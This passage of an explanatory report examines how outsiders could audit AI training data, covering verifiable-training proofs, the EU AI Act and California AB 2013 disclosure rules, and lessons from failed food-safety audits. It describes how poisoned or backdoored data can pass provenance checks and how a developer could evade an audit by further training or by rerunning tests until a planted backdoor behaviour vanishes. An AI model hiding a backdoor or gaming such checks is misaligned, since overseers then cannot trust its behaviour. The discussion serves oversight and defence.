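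A third party could also repeat the entire training run, even on a different type of chip, if the developer shares how it rounded its intermediate results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method that was 220 times as efficient as an early zero-knowledge system on a small image model. For a large model, the second run could still cost many millions of dollars.

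A developer could get around any of these methods by training the approved model a little further before release, so the auditor must also compare the released model with the last recorded checkpoint. If the run began from a downloaded model with a backdoor, even an accurate record of the later training wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

Some proofs with "training" in their name don't address the training data. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a fixed model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test, which is useful given how often benchmark questions leak. But the proof would be equally valid whatever data the model had trained on.

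### An accurate record of a poisoned page

The page of nonsense that researchers traced from the Nepenthes maze into FineWeb would pass every provenance check described so far, because those checks don't test whether the content makes sense. Its crawl record is accurate, and a signed training record could correctly show that a model had trained on it.

Provenance describes a document's history, but harm depends on what a model learns from the document, so better records wouldn't show whether it is harmful. In one extreme case, training on lists of numbers made models prefer owls. An auditor could confirm the source of every number and still have no way to see that the lists would have this effect.

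Records can show that a known item is absent from the training data. Liu and Sharma's system fingerprints the training text so that a verifier can search for any passage and confirm that the model never trained on it. An auditor could use this to check for test questions, known poison or text from a withdrawn dataset. The search would miss reworded versions, which have different fingerprints, and harmful text that nobody has listed.

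An auditor could reasonably sign a statement that the model trained only on certain files, that those files came from certain crawls, and that they contain no exact copies of listed items. A statement that the data is free of poison would need a different kind of evidence, and auditors face the same limits as developers in searching, sampling and scanning for backdoors.

### What the EU and California require

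The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty began on August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it from August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to amend other parts of the AI Act but left this duty in place, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

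The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets what it calls a "common minimal baseline". Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* explains that, for text, images, audio and video, companies give the amount of data as a broad range, the date collection ended, and yes-or-no answers about the kinds of sources. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Dolma 3 would fall in the same range as a dataset a thousandth of its size.

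In the template, developers also list the web domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%. This list could help a large publisher find out whether a developer used its articles. It is less useful for finding poisoned data, since a hijacked blog or an abandoned wiki would probably be among the other 90%.

Companies have disclosed even less than the template asks for. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin collects the summaries and grades them using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). According to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found 80 summaries by early December 2026 and believed that another 46 models should have had one. Of the 64 it had graded, 27 received a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and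 Meta. The best grades went mostly to smaller European projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus, so detailed disclosure is possible, at least for developers with less to hide from competitors.

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes problems with the filings in August. No company had named the websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl but not which crawls, which is like a food company naming its supplier but not the lot code. If one month's crawl turned out to be contaminated, outsiders couldn't tell which models had trained on it. Some wording was too vague to check. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain day, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to remove illegal content. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still on AIAL's list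 of missing summaries in December.

Companies that don't comply risk fines, and the AI Office is investigating, according to a Euractiv report cited in AIAL's tracker. The Act also requires most companies to keep fuller technical documentation, including where their data came from and how they selected it, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Officials could therefore see much more than the public does, but they would still be reading the company's own account.

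California's AB 2013 has required developers to post information about their training data since January 1, 2026. This includes the data's general sources and approximate size, which can be a range, according to the legal research institute LawAI. The law covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so the duty could extend to many companies that adapt someone else's model.

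California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level" summary of training data but doesn't define the term or provide a way to enforce compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted disclosures by the deadline. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic filings as broad descriptions that lack details about individual datasets. xAI sued to overturn the law, and AI CERTs' *California’s Data Transparency Law* reports that a federal judge refused to block it while the case proceeds.

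Neither law requires an independent audit of the training data, and a developer could make every disclosure the laws require without recording any hashes. The disclosures may still help copyright owners and researchers ask better questions.

### A "superior" rating for a contaminated plant

Food companies have relied on private audits for decades, and some of those audits failed badly. In March 2008, an auditor from AIB International, a private inspection firm, rated the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". Within a year, investigators had traced a *Salmonella* outbreak to the plant. More than 700 people were known to have fallen ill, and the infection may have contributed to nine deaths.

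Kellogg required the audit before it would buy from the plant, but the peanut company paid for it. The *New York Times* reported in March 2009 that the auditor had less than a day to inspect the whole plant and didn't know that peanuts readily carry *Salmonella*. The audit didn't require a *Salmonella* test. Nestlé, another potential customer, had sent its own inspectors to the plant in 2002 and decided not to buy there. AIB had less reason to find problems than Nestlé's inspectors did, because its client was the company it was inspecting.

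On about a dozen occasions in 2007 and 2008, the peanut company shipped products after a laboratory had found *Salmonella* in them, in some cases because a second test was negative. If the bacteria are spread so thinly that a test finds them one time in ten, a second sample from the same lot will be negative nine times in ten, though the lot is as dangerous as before.

A developer could wrongly approve a suspicious dataset by training a small test model on it, seeing a planted behaviour, and repeating the run until the behaviour disappeared. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, results varied widely between runs with the same backdoor, so a second result could easily look much better by chance. An auditor should ask for every test result, including those from datasets the developer later approved.

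An overall score can also hide a serious fault that the auditor did notice. In July 2011, an auditor gave the cantaloupe packing shed at Jensen Farms in Colorado 96 points out of 100, but noted on the first page of the report that the wash water contained no disinfectant. *Listeria* from the farm's melons killed at least 33 people that year. A data audit with a single grade could hide an unexplained file in the same way, so it would be safer to report separately on the files, their sources, the training run and the search for known hazards. AIAL's grades call for similar caution because they measure how well a company describes its data, and a poisoned dataset could still earn an A+.

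Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent checks found that 59% did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

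The experiment changed several things at once, and measuring smoke is much easier than looking for poison in text. But an AI regulator could copy most of the design by charging developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and having a second team repeat part of the work. The auditors could also follow the order of steps in Liang and colleagues' protocol, in which the developer would hand over signed hashes of all its data files and training records before the auditors announced which ones they wanted to inspect. The Blakely plant knew when its auditor was coming, but a similar warning would help a developer little after it had handed over the hashes, because any file it changed for the visit would no longer match its hash.
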